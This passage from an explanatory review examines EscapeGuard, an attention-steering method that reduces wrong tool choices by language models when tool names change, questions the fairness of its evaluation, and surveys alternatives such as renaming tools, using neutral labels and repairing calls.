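Qi and colleagues report no test of general task performance, such as mathematics, writing or long conversations. EscapeGuard should leave ordinary chat unchanged, because a prompt without tools has no marked tokens. The risk is greater when a prompt includes both tools and other important text, such as a long contract. Attention weights add up to 1, so raising the share for tools from 20% to 38%, as in the example above, cuts the share for everything else from 80% to 62%. EscapeGuard intervened in about 35% to 45% of the requests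 used to measure its speed, so any harm from this shift could affect many requests.

### Reasons for caution about the comparison

The same researchers designed EscapeGuard and the six tool lists, and the probes were trained on changes similar to those in the test. To create conflicts for that training, the researchers renamed tools, rewrote descriptions and changed argument names, three changes that also appear in the test. They give `geo_obs_historical`, the new name in the weather example, as an example of a conflicting name. The test requests were new, but the five original defences had been exposed only to the original tool lists. The probes' training included no distractors, and EscapeGuard reduced errors least on the list with distractors.

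RoTTuning is a fairer comparison because it also trained on changed names, and EscapeGuard's mean on Llama was still less than half of RoTTuning's (17.2% against 35.8%). A stronger test would use changes that another team designed and that were not in any method's training data.

The ablations also raise doubts about how EscapeGuard works. Averaged over Llama and Qwen and the six lists, the error rate was 40.1% without a defence and 16.4% with EscapeGuard. Raising attention to randomly chosen tokens instead of the tool definitions brought it down to 23.9%, about two thirds of the same improvement. Tool definitions may fill most of a short prompt, so many of the random tokens could have come from them, but Qi and colleagues don't report how many did. Choosing random tokens only from outside the definitions would settle this. On ordinary benchmarks, random tokens gave only about 40% of EscapeGuard's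 reduction in wrong tools, which is better evidence that the target matters.

The six lists may also be harder than typical changes to a tool. New tool names could not reuse any important word from the original, so `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`, whereas a real update might produce `send_email_v2`. By comparison, *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports that seven models succeeded on an average of 97.9% of ordinary tasks and 91.8% after the tools' interfaces changed. Corrupted tool results reduced success much further, to 45.5%.

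### When the developer can't reach inside the model

EscapeGuard needs access to a model's hidden states and attention scores, which developers can get from open models like Llama but not from models available only through an API. Qi and colleagues could therefore test GPT-6.1 Sol only without the defence. Its mean error rate over the six lists was 15.8%, slightly lower than Llama's with EscapeGuard. It still made far more errors when tools had new names, so a stronger model has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

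A developer can instead change the tools' names. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* repeatedly prompts a model to name a tool from its description, then picks the name most similar to the others. Qi and colleagues measure preferences in a similar way, but this method matches the name to the model's preference instead of correcting the preference. It needs only the model's output, although each model may prefer different names.

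Tajdini and colleagues take the opposite approach and hide tool names permanently. A small program replaces each name with a neutral label such as `function_01` and translates the model's calls back before they run. Training uses varied tool lists and penalises the model for making different choices when given equivalent lists. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 56.1% accuracy on new kinds of changed lists, compared with 40.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, accuracy was 54.2%, so the penalty added only about two points. Accuracy on unchanged lists did not fall (74.9% against 73.3%).

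Neutral labels can lower the accuracy of a model that hasn't trained with them. Adding them to a 4-billion-parameter model after ordinary training lowered its accuracy on changed lists from 76.4% to 73.4%. Even the version trained with neutral labels did worse on τ²'s customer-service tasks than the ordinary version with its original names, on both changed and unchanged lists.

Another option is to repair a faulty call after the model writes it. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies this for tools that work as before but have a changed interface. The application checks the call and corrects it to fit the new interface. If an argument has been renamed, for example from `date` to `temporal_ref`, a developer who keeps a record of the change could do this with a simple lookup.
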